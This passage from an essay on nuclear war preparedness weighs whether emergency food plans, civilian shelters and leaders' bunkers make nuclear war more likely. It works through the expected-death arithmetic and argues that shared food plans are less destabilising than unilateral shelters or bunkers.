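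Preparations would increase expected deaths only if they made war much more likely. Suppose a war would kill five billion people without preparations and three billion with them. Expected deaths would then rise only if the preparations increased the chance of war by more than two-thirds. Rivers and colleagues cite estimates of about 1 per cent a year for the chance of nuclear war, so it would have to rise above about 1.67 per cent a year.

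Emergency food alone seems unlikely to cause an increase that large. The largest war in the 2022 study kills 360 million people before any famine begins, and an attacker would still have to fear retaliation. Ross also notes that the US Defense Department's assessments of nuclear strikes have covered only their immediate military effects. If planners were not counting the famine, reducing it would hardly change their decisions.

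Whether protection makes war more likely depends largely on who receives it. Food plans shared by many countries give none of them much advantage in a war. A country that suddenly moved its own population into shelters during a crisis could provoke a first strike, as a missile shield could. Bunkers for leaders have the worst balance of benefit and danger, because they save very few people and remove a personal reason for those leaders to avoid war.
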